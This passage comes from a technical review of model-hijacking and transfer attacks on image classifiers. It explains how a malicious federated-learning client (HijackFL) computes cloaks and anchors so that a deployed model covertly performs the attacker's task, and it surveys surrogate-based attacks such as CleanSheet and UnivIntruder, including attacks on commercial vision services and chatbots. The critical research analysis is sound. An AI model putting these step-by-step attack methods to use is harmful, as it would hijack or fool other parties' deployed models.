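If $G$ is the current global model and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the weights that client $i$ returns, the new global model is

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\,(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_m)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $m$ is the number that take part in a round, and $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves. Li and colleagues use $n = 50$, $m = 5$ and $\eta = 10$. This makes $\eta/n$ one fifth, so the server adds the plain average of the five changes.

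A malicious client can compute the cloaks using one of its copies as a surrogate for the finished model. It still trains honestly on its share of the deployed task and returns the resulting updates, so the server has nothing unusual to detect. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker has labeled images for the attacker's task and can query the finished model after deployment.

### Matching digits to classes

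The attacker first decides which of the model's classes will represent each digit. In an invented example, the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the model's classes are airplane, automobile, bird and truck. HijackFL always reserves the model's last class for another purpose, so truck can't represent a digit.

The attacker feeds 100 unaltered images of each digit to the local copy of the model and counts its predictions. All the numbers here are made up.

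| | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Truck (reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 0 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Images of 1 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Images of 2 | 5 | 30 | 45 | 20 |

None of the images shows an airplane, but the model still labels some digits "airplane" more often than others. The greedy rule of Li and colleagues uses these differences to match labels to digits. It first assigns airplane to the digit 1, the pair with the largest count, 60. It then removes that row and column and assigns bird to 2, the pair with the largest remaining count, 45. That leaves automobile for 0.

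A greedy rule doesn't always find the best mapping. Here the digit 0 gets a class that the model predicted for only 10 of the 100 images of 0. Assigning airplane to 0, automobile to 1 and bird to 2 would match 120 predictions in total instead of 115, with at least 25 for every digit.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) report a real case of this problem in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*. They study reprogramming, which makes a pre-trained model perform a new task by adding one trained pattern to all its inputs, and they call the same greedy rule "frequent label mapping". When they used an ImageNet model to recognise CIFAR-10 classes, the best match for automobile was the class "moving van", but the rule had already assigned that class to truck.

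### Anchor features

Each class that represents a digit now needs a goal in feature space. Liang and colleagues took theirs from a real training image, but HijackFL constructs it from noise. The attacker starts with a random picture $r$ and adjusts its pixels to minimise

$$-\log p_y(r)$$

where $p_y(r)$ is the probability that the local model gives to class $y$. Once this probability exceeds 0.99, the attacker stores the picture's feature vector, $a_y = f(r)$, as the anchor feature of class $y$.

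With ten classes and equal scores for the other nine, a probability of 0.99 for class $y$ means its score exceeds each of the others by $\ln(9 \cdot 99) \approx 6.8$. The anchor is therefore well inside the region that the head assigns to the class, so an image whose features are close to the anchor but don't match it will usually still get the right label.

The optimised noise is much like the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues made by gradient ascent, which also received confident labels without looking like anything. The attacker can compute an anchor without a photograph of an airplane, because the anchor only has to be a vector that the head classifies as an airplane with near certainty. It may therefore lie outside the region that the features of real airplane photographs occupy.

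### One cloak for each digit

The attacker combines an image $x$ with a cloak $\delta$ by blending them:

$$x \oplus \delta = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha)\,\delta$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each cloaked image is half digit and half cloak, a far larger change than in the X-ray attack. If $M(h)$ is the class that represents digit $h$, and $D$ is the $L_2$ distance between two feature vectors, the basic goal is to find a cloak $\delta_h$ that minimises

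$$D\big(f(x_h \oplus \delta_h),\, a_{M(h)}\big)$$

over all the labeled images $x_h$ of that digit. A separate perturbation for every image would come closer to the anchor, but it would be of no use for a new image. A shared cloak has to work for many different handwritten versions of the digit, so it has a better chance of working for versions that the attacker has never seen.

The search can satisfy this objective with a cloak so dominant that the model predicts "airplane" whatever digit lies underneath. In the example, the model would then classify every new image as an automobile with the cloak for 0, an airplane with the cloak for 1 and a bird with the cloak for 2. These responses would depend only on the cloaks, so they would give no information about the image.

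To prevent this, Li and colleagues use the reserved class $y^*$, truck in the example, and call its anchor the negative anchor feature. The full loss for the cloak of digit $h$ is

$$D\big(f(x_h \oplus \delta_h),\, a_{M(h)}\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x_{\bar h} \oplus \delta_h),\, a_{y^*}\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.2$$

where $x_{\bar h}$ is an image of any other digit. With the cloak for 1, an image of a 1 should have the features of an airplane, and an image of a 0 or a 2 should have the features of a truck. A cloak that drowns out the digit can't achieve this, because it would send all the images to the same place. A cloak that achieves both goals turns the model into a detector for one digit, with "airplane" as the positive answer and "truck" as the negative one.

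The computation repeats the same few steps for each digit:

1. Start with a cloak of random noise.
2. Draw labeled images of the digit and an equal number of images of other digits.
3. Blend all of them with the cloak and compute their feature vectors.
4. Compute the loss and change the cloak to reduce it.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 100 steps in total.

A sigmoid function keeps the cloak's pixel values between 0 and 255 throughout. The weights of the local model never change.

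Li and colleagues argue in an appendix that gradient descent on this loss reaches the best possible cloak because the $L_2$ distance is convex and so has no poor local solutions. The distance is convex in the features, but the search changes pixels, and the network that maps pixels to features is not linear, so the argument doesn't guarantee the best cloak. They chose 100 steps because they observed that the optimisation had settled by about that point.

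### Reading the answer

Suppose a new image shows a 1. The attacker doesn't know this, so they make three copies, add a different cloak to each and send all three to the deployed model. With invented probabilities, the responses might be:

| Cloak added | Airplane (1) | Automobile (0) | Bird (2) | Truck (reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak for 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Cloak for 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
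| Cloak for 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The attacker ignores the truck column and finds the highest of the other probabilities, which is 0.81 for airplane. Airplane represents 1, so the answer is 1.

This rule can give the right answer even when the cloaks work poorly. If the 1 were badly written, its own cloak might produce only 0.35 for airplane and 0.55 for truck. The model would then label all three copies "truck", but 0.35 would still be the highest probability outside the truck column. An attacker who received only labels would have no answer, so HijackFL works best on a service that returns probabilities.

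### How well it worked

Li and colleagues tested HijackFL in a simulated federation of 50 clients with equal shares of the data. The server chose five clients per round for 200 rounds, so each client received the model about once every ten rounds. The attacker computed the cloaks once, using the model from round 150, and used them on the final model.

The deployed task was to classify images from CIFAR-10 or from TinyImageNet-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker's task was to recognise MNIST digits or the ten most frequent traffic signs in the GTSRB dataset. Because one of CIFAR-10's ten classes was reserved, only nine could represent digits or signs, so the experimenters left out one digit and one sign in the CIFAR-10 tests. They measured success as accuracy on a separate set of test images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, a smaller network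 designed for phones.

| Deployed task | Attacker's task | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 digits | 92.75% | 59.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 traffic signs | 75.45% | 50.60% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | 10 digits | 79.84% | 61.56% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | 10 traffic signs | 67.33% | 58.08% |

Random guessing would give about 11% accuracy with nine classes and 10% with ten, so the models were performing the attacker's task in every setting. But 92.75% is by far the best result in the table. The eight results average 68%, so the attacker gets a wrong answer about one time in three.

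The attack's success depended heavily on the network. With digits on CIFAR-10 models, the success rate was 34 points lower on MobileNet-V2 than on ResNet-18, although MobileNet-V2 was only two points less accurate on the deployed task (85.92% against 88.03%). A network's accuracy on its own task is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker can hijack it.

Accuracy on the deployed task did not drop, because the attacker sends the same updates as an honest client and the cloaks affect only the attacker's own queries.

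For comparison, Li and colleagues tried four versions of an attack in which the malicious client does change the weights. The client trained on images of the attacker's task, either unaltered or disguised as images of the deployed task. In two versions, it also multiplied its update by five to cancel out the averaging. The final models reached between 5% and 22% accuracy on the attacker's task, and around 10% for digits on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The plots show accuracy on the deployed task dropping in round 150, when the client sends its poisoned update, and recovering as updates from honest clients follow. Those later updates also erase what the model learned of the attacker's task.

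The comparison is somewhat unfair to poisoning, because the malicious client sent one poisoned update in round 150 and only honest ones after that. It took part in one round in ten on average, so it could expect to take part about five more times before training ended. A more persistent attacker would have poisoned those updates too. The experiment shows that the effect of a single poisoned update fades within 50 rounds, but it doesn't test repeated poisoning.

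### What the mapping contributes

Li and colleagues repeated the attack with a direct mapping, which assigns the model's first class to the attacker's first class, the second to the second, and so on. For traffic signs on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, success fell from 75.45% with the greedy rule to 43.85% with the direct mapping. Both mappings used the same nine CIFAR-10 classes, so the difference came entirely from how they paired signs with classes. The greedy rule also did better in most other settings, although the two mappings did about equally well for digits on a TinyImageNet ResNet-18.

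An attacker who poisons the training data has less reason to care about the mapping, because training can adapt the weights to any mapping. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent attack of this kind, suggests the direct mapping as a simple option and states that its method does not depend on the choice of mapping.

HijackFL has to work with the weights as they are. A linear feature extractor, $f(x) = Wx$, shows why this makes the mapping important. For such an extractor, the features of a cloaked image are

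$$f(x \oplus \delta) = \alpha W x + (1 - \alpha) W \delta$$

The cloak term is the same for every image, so the features of two images $x$ and $x'$ with the same cloak differ by $\alpha W (x - x')$, whatever the cloak is. A cloak can move all digits towards "airplane" together, but it can't make a 1 move further than a 0. The model can separate the two digits only if it already responds more strongly to a 1 than to a 0 in the direction of "airplane". The greedy rule uses the prediction counts as evidence of this.

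A real network isn't linear, so a cloak can also change how the network responds to the digit underneath. The outcome therefore no longer depends on the mapping alone, but a good mapping should still give the search a better starting point.

The evidence from reprogramming is mixed. Cai and colleagues compared mapping rules on 12 image tasks with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 27.2% with random assignments and 37.2% with the greedy rule. Most of the gain came from tasks whose classes resemble those of ImageNet. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 62.9%. The greedy rule did not improve accuracy on traffic signs (46.1% with random assignments, 45.5% with the greedy rule) or house numbers (73.5% and 73.1%).

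Those two tasks are the closest to the ones in HijackFL, where the mapping seemed to matter a great deal. The results may differ because HijackFL uses only 100 steps for each cloak, which leaves little time to recover from a poor start. Chance may also play a part, since Li and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't report how much it varies between runs.

Two other mapping rules beat the greedy one in the same tests. Updating the mapping while the pattern was still changing raised the average to 40.6%, and Cai and colleagues' own method, which counts every class of the model towards every answer with a suitable weight, raised it to 46.7%. HijackFL fixes its mapping before it computes any cloak, and on TinyImageNet it ignores the 89 classes that neither represent a digit nor serve as the reserved class.

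### Cloaks, classes and labeled images

In another test, Li and colleagues used a single cloak for all of the attacker's classes. Success fell to between 11% and 12.5%, about the level of guessing, with identical figures for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. The result for ten digits was 11.35%. In MNIST's test set, 1,135 of the 10,000 images show the digit 1, so the models were probably answering "1" every time.

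A single pattern can sometimes work. Cai and colleagues also used one pattern for all images of a task, and reached over 70% on house numbers. They trained each pattern to produce correct labels, whereas the single cloak had to move each digit's features close to a different fixed anchor. Li and colleagues did not test HijackFL without the negative anchor, so it is not known how much of its success depends on that anchor.

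The experiments varied the number of traffic signs from 2 to 10 and the number of labeled images per sign from 200 to 1,000, with TinyImageNet as the deployed task. More images generally gave better results, as expected if a cloak has to work on unseen images. Surprisingly, success rose with the number of signs until around six or eight and then fell, even though guessing is easiest with two signs, where it would be right half the time.

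Li and colleagues suspect an interaction between the network and the complexity of the deployed task, but leave the question open. The negative anchor suggests another explanation, which they also did not test. With only two signs, the images that should be classified as the reserved class all show the same sign, so the search has little variety in what it must reject.

Because the cloaks don't change the model's weights, an attacker can also use the same copy to prepare one set of cloaks for digits and another for traffic signs. Adding a task doesn't make the earlier cloaks less effective. Poisoning for several tasks would push the client's updates further from those of honest clients, and Li and colleagues expect it to do more damage to the deployed task.

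### When the attacker gets a copy

The global model keeps changing after the attacker computes the cloaks, so the attack depends on the cloaks still working on the final version. Li and colleagues computed cloaks in rounds 10, 50, 80, 100 and 150, tested each set on the model from round 200, and found that later cloaks worked better. They suggest that the attacker wait until the model has almost stopped improving, which a client can check with its own data from the deployed task.

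This is easy in a federation of 50 clients, where a client receives the model about 20 times in 200 rounds and can compute new cloaks each time. It is harder on phones. Daly and colleagues describe a training run for a Japanese keyboard model on Google's older system, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each. About 8.5 million devices contributed over 38 days, an average of 2.3 rounds per device, so a single phone would be unlikely to receive a copy near the end of training.

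Google's newer system removes these copies. Devices upload encrypted training data, and servers train the model inside protected hardware that hides the data even from the operator. A participant could still inspect the finished model if it ships with the product, but would receive nothing during training. HijackFL's assumptions fit a small group of hospitals or banks better than a network of millions of phones.

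### What the feature plots show

Li and colleagues tested whether the cloaks work through feature alignment by plotting the final model's features for images of one digit and for photographs of the CIFAR-10 class that represents it. They used t-SNE, which places long vectors on a flat map so that similar ones usually end up close together. The digits and the photographs formed separate groups without the cloak, but the two groups largely overlapped when the cloak was used.

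The method doesn't require this overlap. The cloaks push the digits' features toward anchors made from noise, and the model could have labeled the cloaked digits as airplanes even if their features had been unlike those of any photograph. The overlap suggests that the anchor for this class, or at least the place where the cloaked digits end up, is close to the real training data.

But the plot covers only one pair of classes, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full feature space. Sabour and colleagues tested their altered images more strictly, by comparing nearest neighbours and running statistical tests on the features. Li and colleagues report no such measurements for cloaked digits and real photographs, so the plot is weaker evidence of alignment than the results for individually altered images.

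### Limits on classes and queries

HijackFL needs one model class for each of the attacker's classes, plus the reserved one. A CIFAR-10 model has ten classes, so it can classify only nine of the ten digits. Li and colleagues describe this as a limit of all existing hijacking attacks. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since presented a method for tasks that have a different number of classes from the model, but the attacker has to manipulate the model and balance its performance on the two tasks.

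The limit may not be necessary for HijackFL itself. The attacker always knows which cloak they have added, so they don't have to read the answer from the predicted class. Each cloak could map its own digit to "airplane" and all others to "truck", and the attacker would choose the digit whose cloak produced the highest probability of "airplane". Two model classes would be enough for any number of digits. However, the attacker could no longer match each digit with a class that the model already favours for it. Li and colleagues did not test this variant.

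Such a change would not reduce the number of queries. HijackFL sends one query per cloak for every image, so the 9,000 test images for nine digits require 81,000 queries. An attacker could instead stop at the first cloak that gives a confident result. If all digits were equally common and only the right cloak gave such a result, this would take an average of five queries per image, or about 50 for a task with 100 classes.

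## What a surrogate model contributes

An attacker who participates in federated learning receives the target model itself, at an earlier stage of its training. Other attackers have to download or train a surrogate. Their attack works better the more similarly the surrogate and the target model respond to the same pixel changes.

### Why a perturbation carries over

Suppose the attacker changes a picture by a small step of length $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the score of a chosen class fastest on the surrogate. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of that score on the surrogate and on the target model, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The score on the target model then rises by approximately

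$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

An attacker with full access to the target model would raise it by $\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of that increase that the surrogate's perturbation achieves. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.0026. If the gradients of the two networks have a cosine of 0.1, the surrogate's perturbation is nearly 40 times as effective as a random one of the same length.

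Similar training pictures and tasks help explain why networks agree this much. If trunks and tusks identify elephants in the training pictures, training rewards any network for responding to them, so a perturbation that imitates a tusk will affect most of these networks. But each network also has quirks that come from its architecture and random starting weights. A long search on a single surrogate can exploit those quirks, and the part of the perturbation that does so has no effect on the target model.

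Errors transfer between models more easily than chosen labels do, because any of 999 wrong classes counts as an error for an ImageNet network, while a chosen label requires the target model to output one particular class. This fits the results of Sabour and colleagues, whose altered images often caused errors on other networks but rarely received the guide image's label.

A feature vector from the surrogate doesn't transfer to the target model. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts can't be expected to use their 512 features in the same way, and DenseNet-121 has 1,024 features. An attacker who makes an image match a photograph's features on the surrogate can only hope that the two will also have similar features in the target model.

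### Attacking the middle of the network

An attacker can choose which layer of the surrogate to work on. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared the output with intermediate layers. For a given layer and class, they trained a small auxiliary network to estimate from the layer's activations $f_l(x)$ how likely the picture is to belong to class $c$. They then altered pictures to maximise

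$$p\big(c \mid f_l(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}$$

The first term makes the activations typical of the chosen class. The second term, which was left out in some tests, rewards moving the activations away from their starting point. The comparison attack maximised the class probability at the output and used momentum, which averages the gradients over several steps.

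All the networks were trained on ImageNet. No pixel could change by more than 16 of 255 levels. The table shows how often the target model gave the chosen label.

| Surrogate | Target model | Output | Middle layer, first term only | Middle layer, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 1.4% | 15.5% | 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 18.1% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 24.3% |
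| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

Success was highest with the surrogate's middle layers, and the best layer was the same for each target model. The proposed explanation is that early layers have not yet formed the classes, while late layers process them in ways specific to one network. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the peak it is meant to explain. The choice of surrogate also mattered greatly. In a smaller test with ten classes, VGG-19 had an average success rate of only 2.3%, even with its best layer.

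A second paper from 2020, by several of the same researchers, described an attack on multiple layers at once. It also showed that attacks aimed at a chosen label can transfer between models that share no training images, as long as both models have that class.

The gap between the two kinds of attack has since narrowed. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested newer methods with a ResNet-50 surrogate on seven families of ImageNet networks. Logit Margin, a method that works on the class scores, averaged 40.6%. This shows that the very low 2020 figures for attacks on the output partly reflect the losses used at the time. It doesn't show that class scores now work better than middle layers did in 2020, because Xu and colleagues aimed at a single class and by default allowed changes twice as large.

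### A copy of the target model

HijackFL has the strongest surrogate, since the attacker's copy has the same architecture as the finished model and comes from only 50 training rounds earlier. Training continued from the same weights, so the features probably kept much of their meaning, and an anchor computed in round 150 could still serve as a target in round 200.

HijackFL's success rates therefore say little about an attacker who has to train a separate model.

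### A surrogate trained on the same data

Many companies train their models on public datasets, and an attacker who knows which dataset a company used can train surrogates on it. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Network by Analyzing Training Data*. They use "hijacking" to mean forcing a model to output a chosen label, rather than making it perform the attacker's task. Their attack, CleanSheet, requires part of the target model's training data but no queries to the model or knowledge of its architecture.

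The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a model learns to associate a trigger pattern with a chosen class. Ge and colleagues argue that ordinary training already creates such associations, for example between the typical features of elephants and the label "elephant". An attacker who can extract those features from the training data can use them as a trigger without tampering with the data.

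CleanSheet trains a teacher network on the known data, then trains student networks of other architectures on both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. It searches for one trigger that works on all of them. The trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $M$, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$T(x) = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. HijackFL blends images similarly, but with a fixed weight of one half at every pixel.

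Across 79 normally trained models, the average success rate was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100, 95.0% on house numbers, about 92% on traffic signs and 70.3% on ImageNet. Ge and colleagues found that performance depended only slightly on how much of the training data the attacker had.

CleanSheet averaged 52.9% when Xu and colleagues ran it on ImageNet. It reached between 52% and 70% on families of convolutional networks, but only 25% on vision transformers and 28% on Swin, another transformer design. They point out that CleanSheet trains only light convolutional surrogates. They were comparing CleanSheet with their own method, which their test favours, but the difference between architectures is large. Training a surrogate on the same data as the target apparently does not make up for a very different architecture.

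### A surrogate trained on other classes

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) study attacks in which the surrogate lacks the class that the attacker wants the target model to predict. They built 30 broad classes, each from five ImageNet classes, and divided them into two sets of 15. They trained the attacker's two surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on one set and target models of six architectures on the other.

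The attacker first sends ordinary pictures from the surrogates' classes to the target model and counts which labels they receive. If the target model often labels lizards "snake", the attacker can use lizard in place of snake and perturb pictures to look like lizards to the surrogates. Counting the labels requires only the target model's predicted labels, and the researchers note that an attacker could guess many of the pairs without any queries. HijackFL's greedy mapping starts from the same kind of count.

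The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six target models, with the same budget of 16 levels.

| Label wanted from the target model | Stand-in class on the surrogates | Attack on the output | Attack on middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (either of two classes) | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
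| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

In all of these pairs, including the ones that failed, the target models had often given pictures of the stand-in class the wanted label, so a high count does not guarantee success. In a harder split, with all the dogs on one side and all the cats and vehicles on the other, the middle-layer attack reached between 5.6% and 44.8%.

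Inkawhich and colleagues also tried ImageNet surrogates on networks trained to recognise places. Success ranged from 6.6% to 80.8% across 20 pairs of classes. The best result was for "shoe shop", which both datasets contain. The best pair without a shared class reached 59.5%, with "mountain tent" standing in for "campsite".

Querying the target model helps when transfer alone is too weak. With a surrogate trained on monkeys, the middle-layer attack got the target model to output the weasel family label 24% of the time. Refining the perturbation with gradients estimated from the target model's responses raised success to 61% after 500 queries and 81% after 1,000. Without a surrogate, the same query method reached 12% after 500 queries and 30% after 1,000. This attack needs new queries for each picture, whereas HijackFL prepares its cloaks once.

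### A surrogate trained on another dataset

*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) points out that several earlier, supposedly cross-dataset attacks trained their perturbation generators on one dataset but computed the loss with a classifier trained on the target model's dataset. The attacker was therefore using data that should have been unavailable in that scenario.

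Their own attack, CD-MTA, uses only ImageNet for training. A generator network receives a source picture and a picture of the class the attacker wants, and produces a perturbation for the source. Training rewards it for giving the altered picture $x_s'$ middle-layer activations that point in the same direction as those of the wanted picture $x_t$:

$$L = 1 - \cos\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the two sets of activations, so the loss is zero when they point in exactly the same direction.

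A second loss applies a similar comparison to the generator's own encoder. Neither loss uses a class label, so the attacker can later target a class that the surrogate has never seen, using only a picture of that class.

CD-MTA's success rates were low, between 4.8% and 21.1% on classifiers for bird species, aircraft and car models, depending on the surrogate and the target model. The two older methods in the comparison stayed below 2%. With 200 bird species, a perturbation with no effect would succeed about 0.5% of the time, so CD-MTA's 6% to 13% on birds is a real effect, though an attacker could rarely rely on it.

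CD-MTA has hardly any effect on small pictures with ten classes. If an attacker tries every picture with each of the ten classes as the target, a useless perturbation succeeds exactly 10% of the time, because the classifier always gives some label. CD-MTA scored 9% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 7% on STL-10, a similar set of photographs. It was clearly above 10% only on house numbers, where it scored 16% to 19%.

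### A general image-text model as the only surrogate

Xu and colleagues report far higher success with a surrogate that has no particular connection to the target model. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses CLIP, which can act as a classifier for any list of classes by comparing a picture's vector with the vectors of the class names. The attacker needs the target model's full list of labels, its input resolution and a public dataset, which may contain different classes. The attacker doesn't need any of the target model's training data or to query the model.

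UnivIntruder computes one perturbation for a chosen class and adds it to every picture. For each public picture $x$ with class name $y$, it compares two changes in CLIP's vector space, where $E_I$ and $E_T$ turn pictures and text into vectors:

$$D_x = E_I(\hat{x}) - E_I(x), \qquad D_t = E_T(y_t) - E_T(y)$$

$D_x$ is the change that the perturbation causes, and $D_t$ is the change from the picture's own class name to that of the chosen class $y_t$. The search aligns $D_x$ with $D_t$ and points it away from the corresponding changes for all other labels. Using differences removes peculiarities of the public dataset, such as a blue tint in all its pictures, that would otherwise influence the perturbation. The search also rotates, shifts, scales, flips and partly covers the pictures at random, so that the perturbation can't depend on fine details of CLIP.

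With a budget of 32 levels, average success was 96.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 67.1% on ImageNet. In a test on CIFAR-10, success fell from 96.3% at 32 levels to 92.9% at 24 and 71.1% at 16. Most of these tests used one target class per dataset, such as "ship" for CIFAR-10, but average success was also at least 90% for each of five other CIFAR-10 classes. If CLIP can't represent a class from its name, four example pictures per class can replace the text.

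CLIP is not a good surrogate for every attack. Xu and colleagues ran three other methods on ImageNet with both a ResNet-50 surrogate and CLIP.

| Method | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% |
| UnivIntruder | not tested | 69.7% |

FFT fine-tunes perturbations in feature space, and CGNC trains a generator. Both nearly match UnivIntruder when their surrogate shares the target model's training data, and lose more than half of their success when it doesn't. But how much a surrogate shares with the target model doesn't determine success by itself. CD-MTA and UnivIntruder both avoid the target model's data, yet their results on CIFAR-10 differ by more than 80 points. UnivIntruder had twice the budget, all the label names and a surrogate trained on a very wide range of images, and the experiments don't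 show how much each of these contributed.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack directly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that it also makes the network a better surrogate. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and obtained an ordinary version of each. The main comparison used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions.

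They altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 16 levels, with the aim of causing any error. The table shows the target models' accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Surrogates | Adversarially trained target models | Ordinary target models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by a further six points on ordinary target models and by a further 35 points on adversarially trained ones. It is safer to compare figures within a column than across a row, because the two groups of target models start from different accuracies. The adversarially trained ones classify only about 59% to 69% of unaltered pictures correctly.

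Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the image features each network relies on. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied mostly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks use the shape of an ostrich, so a perturbation that disrupts it should affect many of them. The evidence for this explanation is a few example pictures, but it is consistent with the metamers of Lukas and colleagues, which looked most like the reference image when the networks were adversarially trained. There were exceptions, since perturbations made with ordinary surrogates transferred well to larger networks of the same family, for instance from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201.

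### Transfer to commercial services

In laboratory tests, the target model is usually a well-known architecture trained on a well-known dataset. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether conclusions from these tests hold for commercial services. The researchers made 36,000 altered pictures using 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm, and sent them to the vision services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba.

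These services return several labels with confidence values, and their labels differ from those of ImageNet. Mao and colleagues therefore matched the labels by hand and ignored those with low confidence. They counted an error if the correct label no longer appeared, and a match if the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The table shows averages for ResNet surrogates trained on ten ImageNet classes.

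| Service | Error | Same wrong label as the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The averages include both good and bad settings, so they represent the results of an attacker who chooses settings at random. The best algorithms raised the error rate by seven or eight points over the baseline algorithm. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the figures depend on the ten classes and on how the labels were matched.

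Earlier laboratory work had found that VGG networks make the best surrogates and that simpler surrogates transfer better, but neither finding held in general for the services. Adversarial training of the surrogate also made little difference for objects, raising the error rate by at most one percentage point. In a separate test in which services had to recognise a person's gender, it lowered the success rate by about two to three points. This suggests that the result of Awad and colleagues may depend on the target model, particularly as the effect they found was largest on adversarially trained models. An attacker seldom knows whether a service uses such a model. The findings don't refute their result, however, because they trained on all of ImageNet rather than on about 5,000 pictures.

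UnivIntruder did much better on commercial systems. With a budget of 16 levels and "hen" as the chosen class, Xu and colleagues report success of up to 84% on image search services and up to 80% on the chatbots GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. These are the highest figures for 100 pictures and one class, so they can't be compared directly with the averages from 2022. But they show that keeping training data and architecture secret doesn't make commercial systems safe.

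### What carries over to foreign starting pictures

Only HijackFL clearly starts from out-of-distribution pictures, and it has a near copy of the target model. Inkawhich and colleagues started from pictures that the target model classified correctly, both in 2020 and in 2021. CleanSheet, UnivIntruder, Awad and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues also altered pictures of the kind the target model was built for. CD-MTA's generator accepts any source picture, but CD-MTA doesn't compare success rates for out-of-distribution pictures and ordinary ones.

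An X-ray has no correct label to lose, so only success in producing a chosen label is relevant. The results on adversarially trained surrogates are therefore not direct evidence. For commercial services, the relevant column is the one for chosen labels, which has the lower figures in most cases.

Chosen labels may well transfer from foreign pictures too. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues counted the labels that target models gave to unaltered pictures from classes outside their training data. The patterns were much the same for ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and VGG-19, so networks trained on the same data seem to label at least some foreign pictures the same way. UnivIntruder computes its perturbations on pictures from other datasets, and they still work on pictures from the target model's own dataset, which suggests that a perturbation need not be tied to one kind of picture. A foreign picture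 may also be easier to push toward a chosen label, because it contains no strong evidence for a known class that the perturbation would have to overcome.

These foreign pictures were still photographs of animals and everyday objects. Training does not push two networks to respond alike to an X-ray or a handwritten digit. Even among ordinary photographs, the success rate depended on the starting picture. With lizard as the stand-in for snake, it was 84% for pictures of monkeys and 32% for pictures of clothing.

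Hijacking is harder still. CleanSheet and UnivIntruder succeed when their perturbation overrides whatever the picture shows, but a cloak must not override the digit underneath. Both the cloak's effect and the model's response to the digit would have to carry over from the surrogate. However, hijackers send their own pictures and may not need to hide the changes, which could therefore be larger. UnivIntruder's success rose with its budget up to 32 levels, and HijackFL's blend can change a pixel by as much as 127.

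One could test how much HijackFL depends on its copy of the global model by training a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from new random weights, computing the cloaks on it and using them on the global model. A second run with a MobileNet-V2 surrogate would also test the effect of a different architecture.

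## How these inputs differ from classic adversarial examples

Nearly all research on small perturbations starts from pictures that the target model classifies correctly. Liang and colleagues argue that their X-ray attack has little in common with that research. They call adversarial attacks and OOD attacks "completely different things", although they accept that the two may use similar optimisation techniques. If they are right, defenses against classic adversarial examples may do little to stop OOD attacks.

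The table compares the two. Hijacking inputs have a column of their own, because cloaked digits differ from the altered X-ray in several respects.

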